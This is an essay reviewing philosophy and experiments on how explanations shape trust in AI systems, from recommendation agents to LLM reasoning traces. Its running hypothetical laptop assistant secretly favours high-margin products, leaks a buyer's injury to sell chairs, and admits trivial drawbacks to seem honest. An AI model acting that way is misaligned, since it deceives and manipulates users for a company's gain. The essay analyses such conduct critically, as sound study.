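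Manzini and colleagues accept that it may be a mistake to base trust on the idea that AI systems have inner states. But they don't think users should fall back on reliance alone, because reliance depends on regular behaviour, which is often hard to find in AI systems. A system that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its users nor its developers intended.

They describe two ways alignment can fail. The first is by accident, as when developers train a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness, and it might then give convincing but unsafe advice. The second is through a company's incentives. A user may think of a holiday assistant as a trusted friend, when by design it tends to book flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access to her.

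The shop may have told the laptop assistant to favour high-margin models, or engineers may have trained it on ten years of sales by staff who earned commission, so that it learned to recommend whatever they used to push. The student would see the same recommendations in both cases. She would also find it hard to learn which had happened, because developers know far more than users about what a system optimises for.

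"The developer" may be several companies. Manzini and colleagues note that one company may develop a model and another may turn it into a product. The laptop assistant might involve an AI company that trained the language model, a shop that wrote the assistant's instructions and a manufacturer that pays for a place near the top of the list. The student may have good reason to trust the AI company but not the shop or the manufacturer.

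### Trusting AI as one trusts an institution

People go to hospitals without knowing the motives of everyone who works there. Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers call this attitude confidence, as distinct from trust. Confidence rests on laws, professional norms and certificates, and is especially appropriate when the other party may legitimately have competing interests. A shop, for example, is entitled to make money. If the law required the shop to disclose paid rankings, and inspectors enforced this, the student would have less need to judge its goodwill.

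In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) propose an institutional account of trustworthy AI. They think that earlier accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or reduce it to reliability. To avoid both, they build on Purves and Davis's work on trust in institutions and treat AI as a complex system embedded in a larger institution. On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the setting and publicly provides evidence of both.

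The high-margin assistant could be competent at finding laptops that work, but it would fail to respond to the right facts if it let the shop's margin outweigh the student's budget and needs. An explanation that only the student sees would also be poor public evidence, since nobody could compare it with what other customers were told. A published ranking rule that outsiders can test would be better evidence.

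However, Purves and colleagues apply the idea of trustworthiness only to AI that informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. Deciding whether the student may pay in instalments is such a decision, but choosing a laptop for her doesn't seem to be. Their account might therefore cover the shop's credit check but not the assistant on the same page. That scope seems too narrow for judging advice, because in both cases she has reason to care whether the system responds to the right facts.

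### Goals, tendencies and company interests

A customer who complains that an assistant "just wants to make money" may be referring to the goal that people trained or instructed it to pursue, the tendencies it shows, or the interests of the company behind it. An explanation can describe one of these accurately without mentioning the others.

| What the explanation discloses | What it is about | What it leaves open |
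|---|---|---|
| The shop instructed the assistant to pick the laptop that best fits the buyer's needs | Goal | Whether its picks follow the instruction, and what the shop earns from them |
| Own-brand laptops are 20% of the range but 45% of the assistant's first choices | Tendency | Whether anyone intended this, or own-brand laptops simply suit more people |
| The shop earns $210 on this laptop and $90 on the next one | Company interest | Whether the difference affected the ranking |

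The distinction affects what the student should expect next. If the assistant favours own-brand laptops because the shop told it to, it will probably stop when the shop changes the instruction. If it learned to favour them from old sales records, it may continue even after the shop tells it to consider only the buyer's needs. The shop's interests help her predict which instructions it will give and which faults it will repair. If the shop never wanted the bias but discovers that it brings in $40,000 a year, it has a reason to leave the bias alone. A bias that began by accident can then become the shop's policy, even though the software hasn't changed.

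Almost every shop has an interest in high margins, so that interest alone is weak evidence of a biased ranking. A shop that depends on returning customers also has an interest in suiting them. Learning that the shop earns $210 on a laptop should make the student look more closely at the ranking, but she couldn't conclude that the margin had influenced it without information about the goal or the tendency.

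### When a fault could be one of ability or motive

Suppose the student tells the assistant that she wants a light laptop because of a back injury, and a week later a firm that sells office chairs writes to her about back pain. She may well think the assistant has betrayed her confidence, but the leak could also be a failure of ability, because keeping secrets is part of doing some jobs well. Even a kind pharmacist is bad at the job if he reads prescriptions aloud across the counter.

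Extending this reasoning to every fault of motive, and so calling the high-margin assistant incompetent at serving buyers, would hide a difference that matters to her. Better engineering would stop the software from leaking information about her injury through careless record storage, but if the shop sold that information, better engineering might help it sell more.

A less obvious possibility is that the assistant disclosed the student's injury to get her a discount on a chair. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. Similarly, the assistant would be benevolent but lack integrity, because it would have served one of the student's interests while breaking a principle she accepts.

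### Whether people attribute motives to machines

People might form beliefs about a machine's motives whether or not philosophers think those beliefs are justified. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, conclude from a laboratory experiment that consumers treat shopping agents as "social actors" and perceive benevolence and integrity in them. They note that users may worry that an agent works for a merchant or manufacturer rather than for them.

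*Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Benbasat, 2004) gives more detailed figures from an experiment with 120 students, none of whom owned a digital camera. The students used an agent built for the experiment to choose one camera for a friend and another for a relative. They then rated the agent on nine-point scales, with averages of 5.55 for competence, 6.18 for benevolence and 6.04 for integrity, all slightly above the midpoint of 5.

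The ratings also suggest that the students distinguished between these qualities. Competence correlated with benevolence at 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but with integrity at only 0.34. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.51. If the students had simply given high marks to an agent they liked, these three figures would probably have been closer together. Their intention to use such an agent correlated about as strongly with its perceived benevolence (0.46) as with its perceived competence (0.48), but less strongly with its perceived integrity (0.21).

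The students may not have thought about the agent's motives until they were asked. Páez raises this problem about studies of robots, in which participants may infer an answer from the questions instead of reporting something they had already perceived. The students may also have been judging the people who made the agent. Wang and Benbasat suggest that an easy-to-use agent indicates that its provider cares about users, which is a belief about a company. They later tested how explanations affect the same beliefs.

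There is good evidence that people attribute mental states to language models, but less evidence that they attribute motives to them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. When asked separately about consciousness, 43% gave the lowest possible rating.

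The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers and was right about 62% of the time. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so slightly less often. Participants who considered ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, but they were no more likely to follow it in the task.

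Colombatto and colleagues did not ask participants whether ChatGPT served their interests or kept to principles they accepted. People can believe that a system is able to plan without believing that it plans for their benefit, and a quiz about populations gave participants little reason to wonder about its motives. Studying motive would require a topic on which the adviser or its owner could gain from misleading people. The study also measured beliefs without manipulating them, so it can't show that believing ChatGPT was intelligent caused people to take its advice.

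Páez finds insufficient evidence even on the more basic question of whether people attribute mental states to robots. Some brain-imaging studies found that more human-like robots produced more activity in regions associated with inferring intentions, but another found no such activity for artificial agents, however human they looked. Páez also finds little evidence that attributing mental states leads to trust, and cites a meta-analysis in which a robot's performance had the largest influence on trust. All these studies date from 2019 or earlier. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review with clearer results, in which users consistently ascribed intentions and goals to artificial agents that they acknowledged had none, especially when the agents produced language and responded to what users did.

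Páez doubts that designers should encourage people to attribute mental states to machines, even if people do this and trust the machines more as a result. Some researchers have built systems that explain their actions as a human might explain the same actions, without trying to describe how the system actually decided. Such explanations make a robot easier to deal with, but a user who accepts them may understand its decisions less well than before. Páez contrasts them with live graphical displays of a robot's internal decision process, which are more accurate but make it harder to see the robot as having a human-like mind. On this view, how much opacity is tolerable depends on what the robot is for and what could go wrong. A lonely person may not need to know how a companion robot chooses its words, but the healthcare staff responsible for that person do.

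This risk applies to the laptop assistant. If it tells the student that it knows how tiring a heavy bag can be, she may credit it with sympathy and learn nothing about the ranking. But the conflict Páez describes is with invented human reasons, and a description of a system in terms of aims need not include any. If the assistant truthfully states that 30% of each laptop's score comes from the shop's margin, the student learns both how it ranks laptops and one thing the ranking is meant to achieve.

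## How an explanation becomes evidence about the system that gives it

The student usually reads a paragraph about weight and battery life and has to work out what kind of assistant would have written it, because few assistants will tell her that 30% of a laptop's score comes from the shop's margin. She reasons much as a doctor does. A rash is evidence of measles, or diagnostic of it, if people with measles have it more often than people without. Likewise, an explanation is diagnostic of ability if able assistants give explanations like it more often than poor ones do, and diagnostic of a good motive if assistants that serve the buyer give such explanations more often than assistants that serve the shop.

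### What a good explanation is worth

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant to recommend a laptop, and 60 out of 100 such assistants are able to find suitable ones. Before she reads its explanation, she should put the probability that her assistant is able at 0.60. Suppose also that 80% of the able assistants and 30% of the others give an explanation that seems good to her, because it connects her needs with relevant facts about the laptop. Then 48 able assistants and 12 others give explanations that seem good. If hers gives one, the probability that it is able rises to 48/60, or 0.80. If its explanation seems bad, it is one of the remaining 40 assistants, of which only 12 are able, and the probability falls to 12/40, or 0.30.

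Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. The vertical bar means "given".

P(able | good explanation) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.80

Now suppose every shop adds a language model that can write a fluent paragraph about whichever laptop the assistant picks. Poor assistants then give good explanations 75% of the time, so 30 of them do, along with the same 48 able ones. A good explanation now raises the student's belief only to 48/78, or about 0.62, even if the text is word for word the same as before. Even if she could treat ten good explanations as independent evidence, they would raise her belief only to about 0.74, which is less than a single one did when poor assistants found them hard to produce.

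Beliefs about motive change in the same way. Suppose half the assistants serve the buyer and half serve the shop, and the student's assistant mentions that the laptop it recommends has a loud fan. If 60% of the buyer's assistants admit a drawback and only 10% of the shop's assistants do, her confidence that her assistant serves her rises from 0.5 to 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. But shops may discover that customers buy more readily after a small admission. If half of the shop's assistants then admit a drawback, the same admission raises her confidence only to about 0.55.

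| What the student reads | Belief before | Belief after, if bad systems seldom imitate it | Belief after, if they often do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good explanation (is it able?) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| A bad explanation (is it able?) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A drawback (does it serve her?) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| No drawback (does it serve her?) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

As the table shows, imitation also weakens the warning she would get from a bad explanation or from a missing drawback.

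How easily the text can be imitated can change her decision. With 10 hours to gain and 20 to lose, she should let the assistant order the laptop only if the probability that it has both ability and the right aim exceeds two thirds. Suppose ability and aim are independent and each piece of text bears on only one of them. The probability starts at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so she should not delegate. A good explanation and an admitted drawback, both hard to imitate, raise it to 0.69, and she can then expect to gain about half an hour by delegating. If both are easy to imitate, it rises only to 0.34, and she would lose almost 10 hours on average.

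An explanation is therefore stronger evidence of a good system when it is harder for a bad one to imitate. Apart from any engineering expense, a poor assistant may lack the facts that a good explanation would need. An assistant that serves the shop may lose sales by mentioning a fault that matters to buyers, but would lose almost none by mentioning a trivial one. For a similar reason, Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry prefer cues that are expensive to produce.

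The calculation also shows when a general rise in trust is suspect. In the original example, 60 of the 100 assistants give good explanations, which raise their readers' trust to 0.80, and 40 give bad ones, which lower it to 0.30. The average is 0.60, which is where everyone started. If explanations raised trust in all 100 assistants, then either the readers' initial trust was too low or they were treating weak evidence as strong.

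A real buyer doesn't know these percentages. She has to guess how often good and bad assistants would produce such a text, and she has learned to make such guesses mostly from dealing with people.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of candour in human speakers

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken studied the human version of this problem in an experiment, published in 1978, on how listeners explain why a speaker takes a position. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the set-up. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

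Some participants learned about the lawyer's past. If he had worked with environmental interests, they had reason to expect a knowledge bias, meaning that his own view of the facts was distorted. Others learned about his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. If he was addressing that group, who wanted a clean river, participants had reason to expect a reporting bias, meaning that he would not say what he believed.

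To participants, a lawyer who said what his past predicted seemed sincere but mistaken, while one who said what his audience wanted to hear seemed insincere. Participants thus distinguished a speaker who doesn't know the truth from one who knows it and won't tell it, but both persuaded them less than speakers who said something unexpected.

Wood connects the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners give less weight to the facts as a cause of what someone says when his background or situation would also explain it, and more weight when he speaks against those pressures. Almost any candidate would praise clean rivers to environmentalists, so the speech is poor evidence of what he believes. Fewer insincere candidates would give the same speech to the company's workers, so it is better evidence there. For the same reason, a drawback that an assistant admits is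 good evidence of its motive, as long as the shop would rather not have it mentioned.

Wood reports that some earlier studies failed to find the effect, perhaps because participants had not formed the expectations the researchers intended. She also argues that listeners might suspect bias in any position far enough from their own, even when it was a surprising one for that speaker to take.

This distinction gives the student two reasons to doubt the shop assistant's paragraph of praise. The assistant may have learned about laptops only from manufacturers' brochures, which would be a knowledge bias. Or the shop may have instructed it to leave out how many customers return each model, which would be a reporting bias. Participants in the experiment could tell the two biases apart because someone had told them about the lawyer's past or his audience, but the student sees neither the brochures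 nor the instruction.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they have developed a set of mental mechanisms to guard against being misinformed, whether by accident or on purpose. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, which here means they intend to share it. Benevolence in this sense is close to honesty, which Sperber and colleagues consider the larger problem, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests are rarely exactly the same as ours.

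Children seem to check both the competence and the goodwill of informants from an early age. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate in the past and those who were kind. By age four, children could predict that a dishonest informant would give false information and that an incompetent one would be less reliable, even though such informants usually present themselves as honest and competent.

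People can adjust their trust to the topic and circumstances. They may trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints except when she is selling one. But this takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression. In a study by Willis and Todorov, participants judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs of their faces. Judgments made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit.

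Sperber and colleagues also distinguish vigilance towards a source from vigilance towards what it says. When a speaker presents a logical argument, she wants her audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because they trust her. An explanation works partly like this. If the student already knows that the laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms and that she carries one every day, she can accept the argument for a light machine without trusting the assistant. She has to trust it about whatever she can't check, such as whether it passed over a better laptop.

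In a later reply to a critic, *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends the view that people speak honestly in large part because their listeners are on guard. By this reasoning, an assistant that serves the shop's interests risks little by inventing a reason if no buyer checks it, and more if some buyers check and complain publicly.

The 2010 paper surveys a field and proposes a research programme. It does not test how well adults adjust their trust in daily conversation, which Sperber and colleagues say needs much more work. Their account is also about people, who often meet again and have reputations to protect. Whether the same habits serve us well with software depends on how closely software resembles the people we usually get information from.

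### Comparing the system's explanation with one's own

To judge an explanation, the student needs some idea of what an able assistant would say. One source is what she would say herself. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) built a mathematical model on this idea in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people begin with "belief projection", expecting an AI system to decide as they would themselves. People then compare the system's explanation with the ones they would have given for each possible decision, and revise their prediction accordingly.

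The model concerns software that labels photographs. Its explanations are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that counted most towards the label. A person sees a picture x and a saliency map e, and has to predict which label c the software chose. The model gives her prediction by Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is how likely she thinks the label is before she sees the map. The term p(e | c, x) is how likely she herself would be to give that map as the reason for label c, and the sum runs over all the labels under consideration. To calculate that term, Yang and colleagues measure the similarity s between the software's map and the regions people would mark for the label, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They then set

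p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

so that the likelihood falls off exponentially as the maps become less alike. The number λ determines how fast it falls, and it is the only quantity the researchers adjust to fit the data.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster and a quill, and a viewer thinks the software is 70% likely to have chosen "toaster" and 30% likely to have chosen "quill". The map mostly highlights the quill. It has a similarity of 0.3 to the map she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill. If λ is 4, she is about 7.4 times as likely to have drawn this map for a quill as for a toaster, so her belief that the software chose "quill" rises from 30% to 76%.

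Yang and colleagues tested the model with 89 photographs, 30 of which the software had labelled correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the software had given. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw the saliency maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew their own maps by marking the regions they considered important for the true label or for the alternative.

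Without explanations, participants expected the software to be right in 73% of trials. It was right on 34% of the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. People can label these photographs easily, and participants seem to have assumed that the software could too. The saliency maps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate on photographs the software got wrong. They made predictions about 3 points less accurate on those it got right, because the software sometimes reached the right label by relying on odd parts of the picture.

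The researchers also compared the model with the participants photograph by photograph, using fidelity, the share of predictions that matched what the software had done. Modelled and measured fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the model put the photographs in the same order as the participants did. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The correlation also makes the model's comparison of maps look somewhat more useful than it is, because the model's starting beliefs are the answers of real people who saw the same photographs without maps. In a registered test that is more informative on this point, Yang and colleagues removed the comparison and kept only the starting beliefs, and the model predicted the participants' answers significantly less well.

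### When the system does not work as people do

Comparing a system with oneself works badly if the system reaches its answers in an unfamiliar way. In one experiment, saliency maps made participants' predictions of labels worse on 33 of the 89 photographs, though the participants did not rate the software's ability.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, studied judgments of ability more directly. They also used image-labeling software, and varied whether its explanations made sense to people. Participants who received explanations that made little sense significantly underestimated the software's accuracy, although they could observe it during use. People may therefore trust an able system less than it deserves when its method seems strange.

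In the laptop example, suppose an assistant has found that the factory that made the hinge best predicts whether a customer will be satisfied. The student would have talked about weight and battery life, so if the assistant truthfully names the hinge factory, she may conclude that it knows nothing about laptops. She may also think a useless assistant is competent because it talks about train journeys, as she would have. In both cases, she mistakenly judges the assistant's ability by how well its reasons match her own.

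The same habit could mislead her about motive, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this. If she would mention a loud fan only out of honesty, she may think an assistant that mentions one is being honest, even if it does so because the shop found that such remarks increase sales.

### The shortcut route

So far the student has read the explanation, but many people will skip it or only glance at it. In work on persuasion, Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine a message in detail, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb to something easier to assess, such as who sent it. For example, a buyer might assume that a page with so many technical figures must come from experts.

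People are more likely to take the shortcut when they lack the motivation or ability to examine a message. Liao and Sundar, who apply the distinction to AI, define motivation and ability broadly. A buyer may lack ability because she is tired or knows little about laptops or AI. She may lack motivation because the choice matters little to her or checking would take longer than it is worth.

Experiments suggest that motivation affects whether people automatically accept what they are told. Sperber and colleagues describe one by Gilbert and colleagues, in which participants read invented facts about the Hopi language, such as that a "monishna" is a star, and then learned whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true. Gilbert took this to mean that people believe what they are told before they assess it.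 But the participants had no reason to care what a monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, they did not find this automatic acceptance.

Liao and Sundar use the term "explainability heuristic" for a shortcut in which people take a system's ability to explain itself as a sign that it is capable, without considering what the explanation says. They also mention a related shortcut, in which people take an explanation full of numbers as a sign of intelligence.

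In the earlier example, if all 100 assistants give some explanation, able and poor ones are equally likely to give one, so seeing one should leave the student's belief at 0.60. If she treats any explanation as though it were a good one, which poor assistants seldom give, she raises her belief to 0.80 without evidence.

Shortcuts are sometimes reasonable, because nobody can study every message closely. Liao and Sundar want designers to support the ones that usually give the right answer. If only the makers of good systems added explanations, an explanation would be evidence of a good system and the explainability heuristic would work, but it fails when every maker adds them.

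### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation might affect trust through its content or simply by being given. Researchers can separate these two routes by giving people an explanation without content, which psychologists call "placebic", after placebo pills. If people judge the content, a placebic explanation should raise trust no more than giving no explanation. If they respond to being given an explanation, it should work about as well as a real one.

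The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. They gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

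| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and consider the reason's content only when complying takes some effort.

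The evidence from this famous study is thin. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, recalculates the uncertainty in its results. The empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 14. The claim that it works for small favours but not for large ones rests on a difference of 33 points between the two effects, with a standard error of 19, which chance could plausibly produce. The post also criticises popular accounts for leaving out the large favours and reporting that any reason is as good as a real one.

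Valerie Folkes attempted a partial replication with somewhat different wording in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and did not reproduce the original result. People at copiers were less willing to give way to someone who said he didn't want to wait than to someone who said he felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a more modest claim than the one that became famous.

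Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. People given empty explanations reported levels of trust similar to those given real ones. Eiband and colleagues say only that empty explanations may have this effect, which is appropriate because a study with about ten people in each group can easily miss an effect of the explanations' content.

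Other evidence points the opposite way. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants were given an AI system's prediction to help them decide whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the system had reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and people generally favoured their own intuition. Bogus explanations differ from empty ones because they give the reader something to disagree with. Most people have an opinion about a pop song, and a reason that conflicts with it may make them doubt the system. Someone who has no idea which foods are rich in iron has less to compare an explanation with, and may be more easily satisfied just to be given one.

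## What people conclude about ability from explanations

An explanation can raise a student's opinion of an assistant without making her better at judging when it is right. Suppose that without explanations she accepts 60 of every 100 suitable laptops it recommends and 50 of every 100 unsuitable ones. With explanations, she accepts 75 suitable laptops and 65 unsuitable ones. Her opinion of the assistant has risen, but she is no better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. If she instead accepted 75 suitable laptops and 35 unsuitable ones, the explanations would have helped her judge when the assistant is right. A researcher who showed her only suitable laptops could not distinguish these two cases, because her acceptance rate rises from 60 to 75 percent in both.

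An experiment can separate warranted from unwarranted trust only if the quality of the system or its answers varies. Researchers can give some people a good system and others a bad one to test whether explanations help people judge a system as a whole. They can also use a single system that is sometimes wrong to test whether people learn when to accept its answers. People can get worse at judging the system even if they get better at judging individual answers.

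### A scout robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant searched a simulated town with a scout robot, on three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and called it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to restart the search.

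Some participants worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one that was wrong about 17% of the time because its faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. Some robots gave only their verdict, while others added a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or listed what their camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

The faulty robot's other sensors still worked, so its camera might show an empty room while its microphone picked up unfriendly voices. Such conflicts lowered its confidence, which the robot calculated from all its readings. Its mistakes therefore tended to come with low confidence or conflicting observations.

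| | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Faulty robot: successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Faulty robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Perfect robot: correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Perfect robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time. Participants who got no explanation did worse than that because they overruled the robot when it was right as well as when it was wrong. Those who got either kind of explanation did better than 83%, so they must have learned something about when the robot was wrong. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference.

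Explanations improved participants' decisions but narrowed the gap between their trust in the perfect robot and their trust in the faulty one. Without explanations, participants rated the perfect robot 2.08 points higher on trust. The gap shrank to 0.50 points with observations and to 0.03 with stated confidence. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust lost resolution.

Wang and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. When the explanations included the robot's confidence, people made about as many correct decisions with the faulty robot as with the perfect one, so they had some reason to value the two equally as partners. But the survey asked about the robot's ability, and the faulty robot's camera was broken. A person who thinks the camera works might send the robot ahead into a building where a gunman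 is keeping quiet. With no sound to contradict the camera, the robot's stated confidence would not fall.

Participants also overestimated how much they had learned about the robot's workings. With the faulty robot, people who saw only a confidence figure rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people who saw no explanation, even though a percentage doesn't show how the robot decides. They could not have identified the faulty part from that figure, while people who read the observations might have guessed it.

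### Learning what a system is good at

A user who knows a system's average accuracy may still not know where it fails. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people learn this, using two programs that answered questions about photographs. Both programs did best on questions about actions, followed by attributes such as colour, then objects, and did worst on counting. The newer program correctly answered 88% of action questions but only 60% of counting questions.

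Each participant watched one program answer 100 questions in blocks of four, with one question of each type per block. After every block, participants ranked the questions by how well the program seemed to understand them. Everyone saw the program's five most likely answers and their probabilities, and half also saw an attention map, a kind of saliency map.

By the end, participants who saw the newer program's maps ranked its abilities much more accurately than participants without maps. Their rankings correlated with its actual ranking at 0.92, compared with 0.61 for those without maps. For the older program, the correlations were 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The newer program's maps covered the relevant objects more fully, while the older program's maps were more scattered. If a map covers only two of the five sheep in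 a field, the viewer has a reason to doubt the program's count before checking it.

The program was better at some skills than others, so the study could test whether people had learned its relative strengths. But each group had only ten people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Ranking the skills correctly also doesn't show that someone knows how good the program is at each one. Someone who knows that counting is its weakest skill may still think it counts correctly 90% of the time. Participants without maps also learned a good deal from the program's answers alone, which they could often check against the photograph.

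### When people trust the less useful explanation

Alipour's participants were asked to study the program. Most users have their own work to do and may pay less attention to the system and its explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed that this difference can reverse which explanation people prefer.

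Two online experiments used pictures of 24 plates of food and the question of whether fat made up more than a stated share of each plate's nutrients. In one experiment, participants knew the plate's fat content and predicted what a simulated AI system would decide. In the other, they answered the question themselves, with the AI's advice. The system was designed to make some mistakes, and it explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

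People trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates when they had to predict the AI's decisions, but lists of ingredients when they made their own decisions. In the second experiment, however, they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates.

Both styles could expose a mistake. The system once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the error. On another plate, it listed avocados and bacon where there were apples and beets. The difference may arise because a list looks like a finished conclusion, while a row of pictures makes the reader compare them. A company that chose between these explanations by asking users which they trusted would have chosen the one that hid more errors.

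Buçinca and colleagues could separate warranted from unwarranted trust because the system was sometimes wrong and they recorded whether people noticed. Their comparison also limits what we can conclude from the photograph experiment. Participants in that experiment learned a program's strengths when their only task was to rank it, but they might have learned less while using it for another task.

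### Language-model answers that readers cannot check

Language models can argue fluently for any answer, and research from 2025 suggests that this impresses people too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Users who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

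Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report both findings and ask which kinds of explanation mislead people most. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so most could follow an argument about such a problem but not solve it. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

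The experiment had five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the model's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what several AI companies show their users.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by another model, which argued that the answer was right.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, which argued both for and against it.

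In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
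| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest when people saw the answer with no explanation, and all four kinds of explanation reduced it. Yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is a good reason to think the explanations did help.

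They also describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but summaries of the trace did this too, to a lesser extent. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Only one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points, and they raised acceptance of right answers by more than that.

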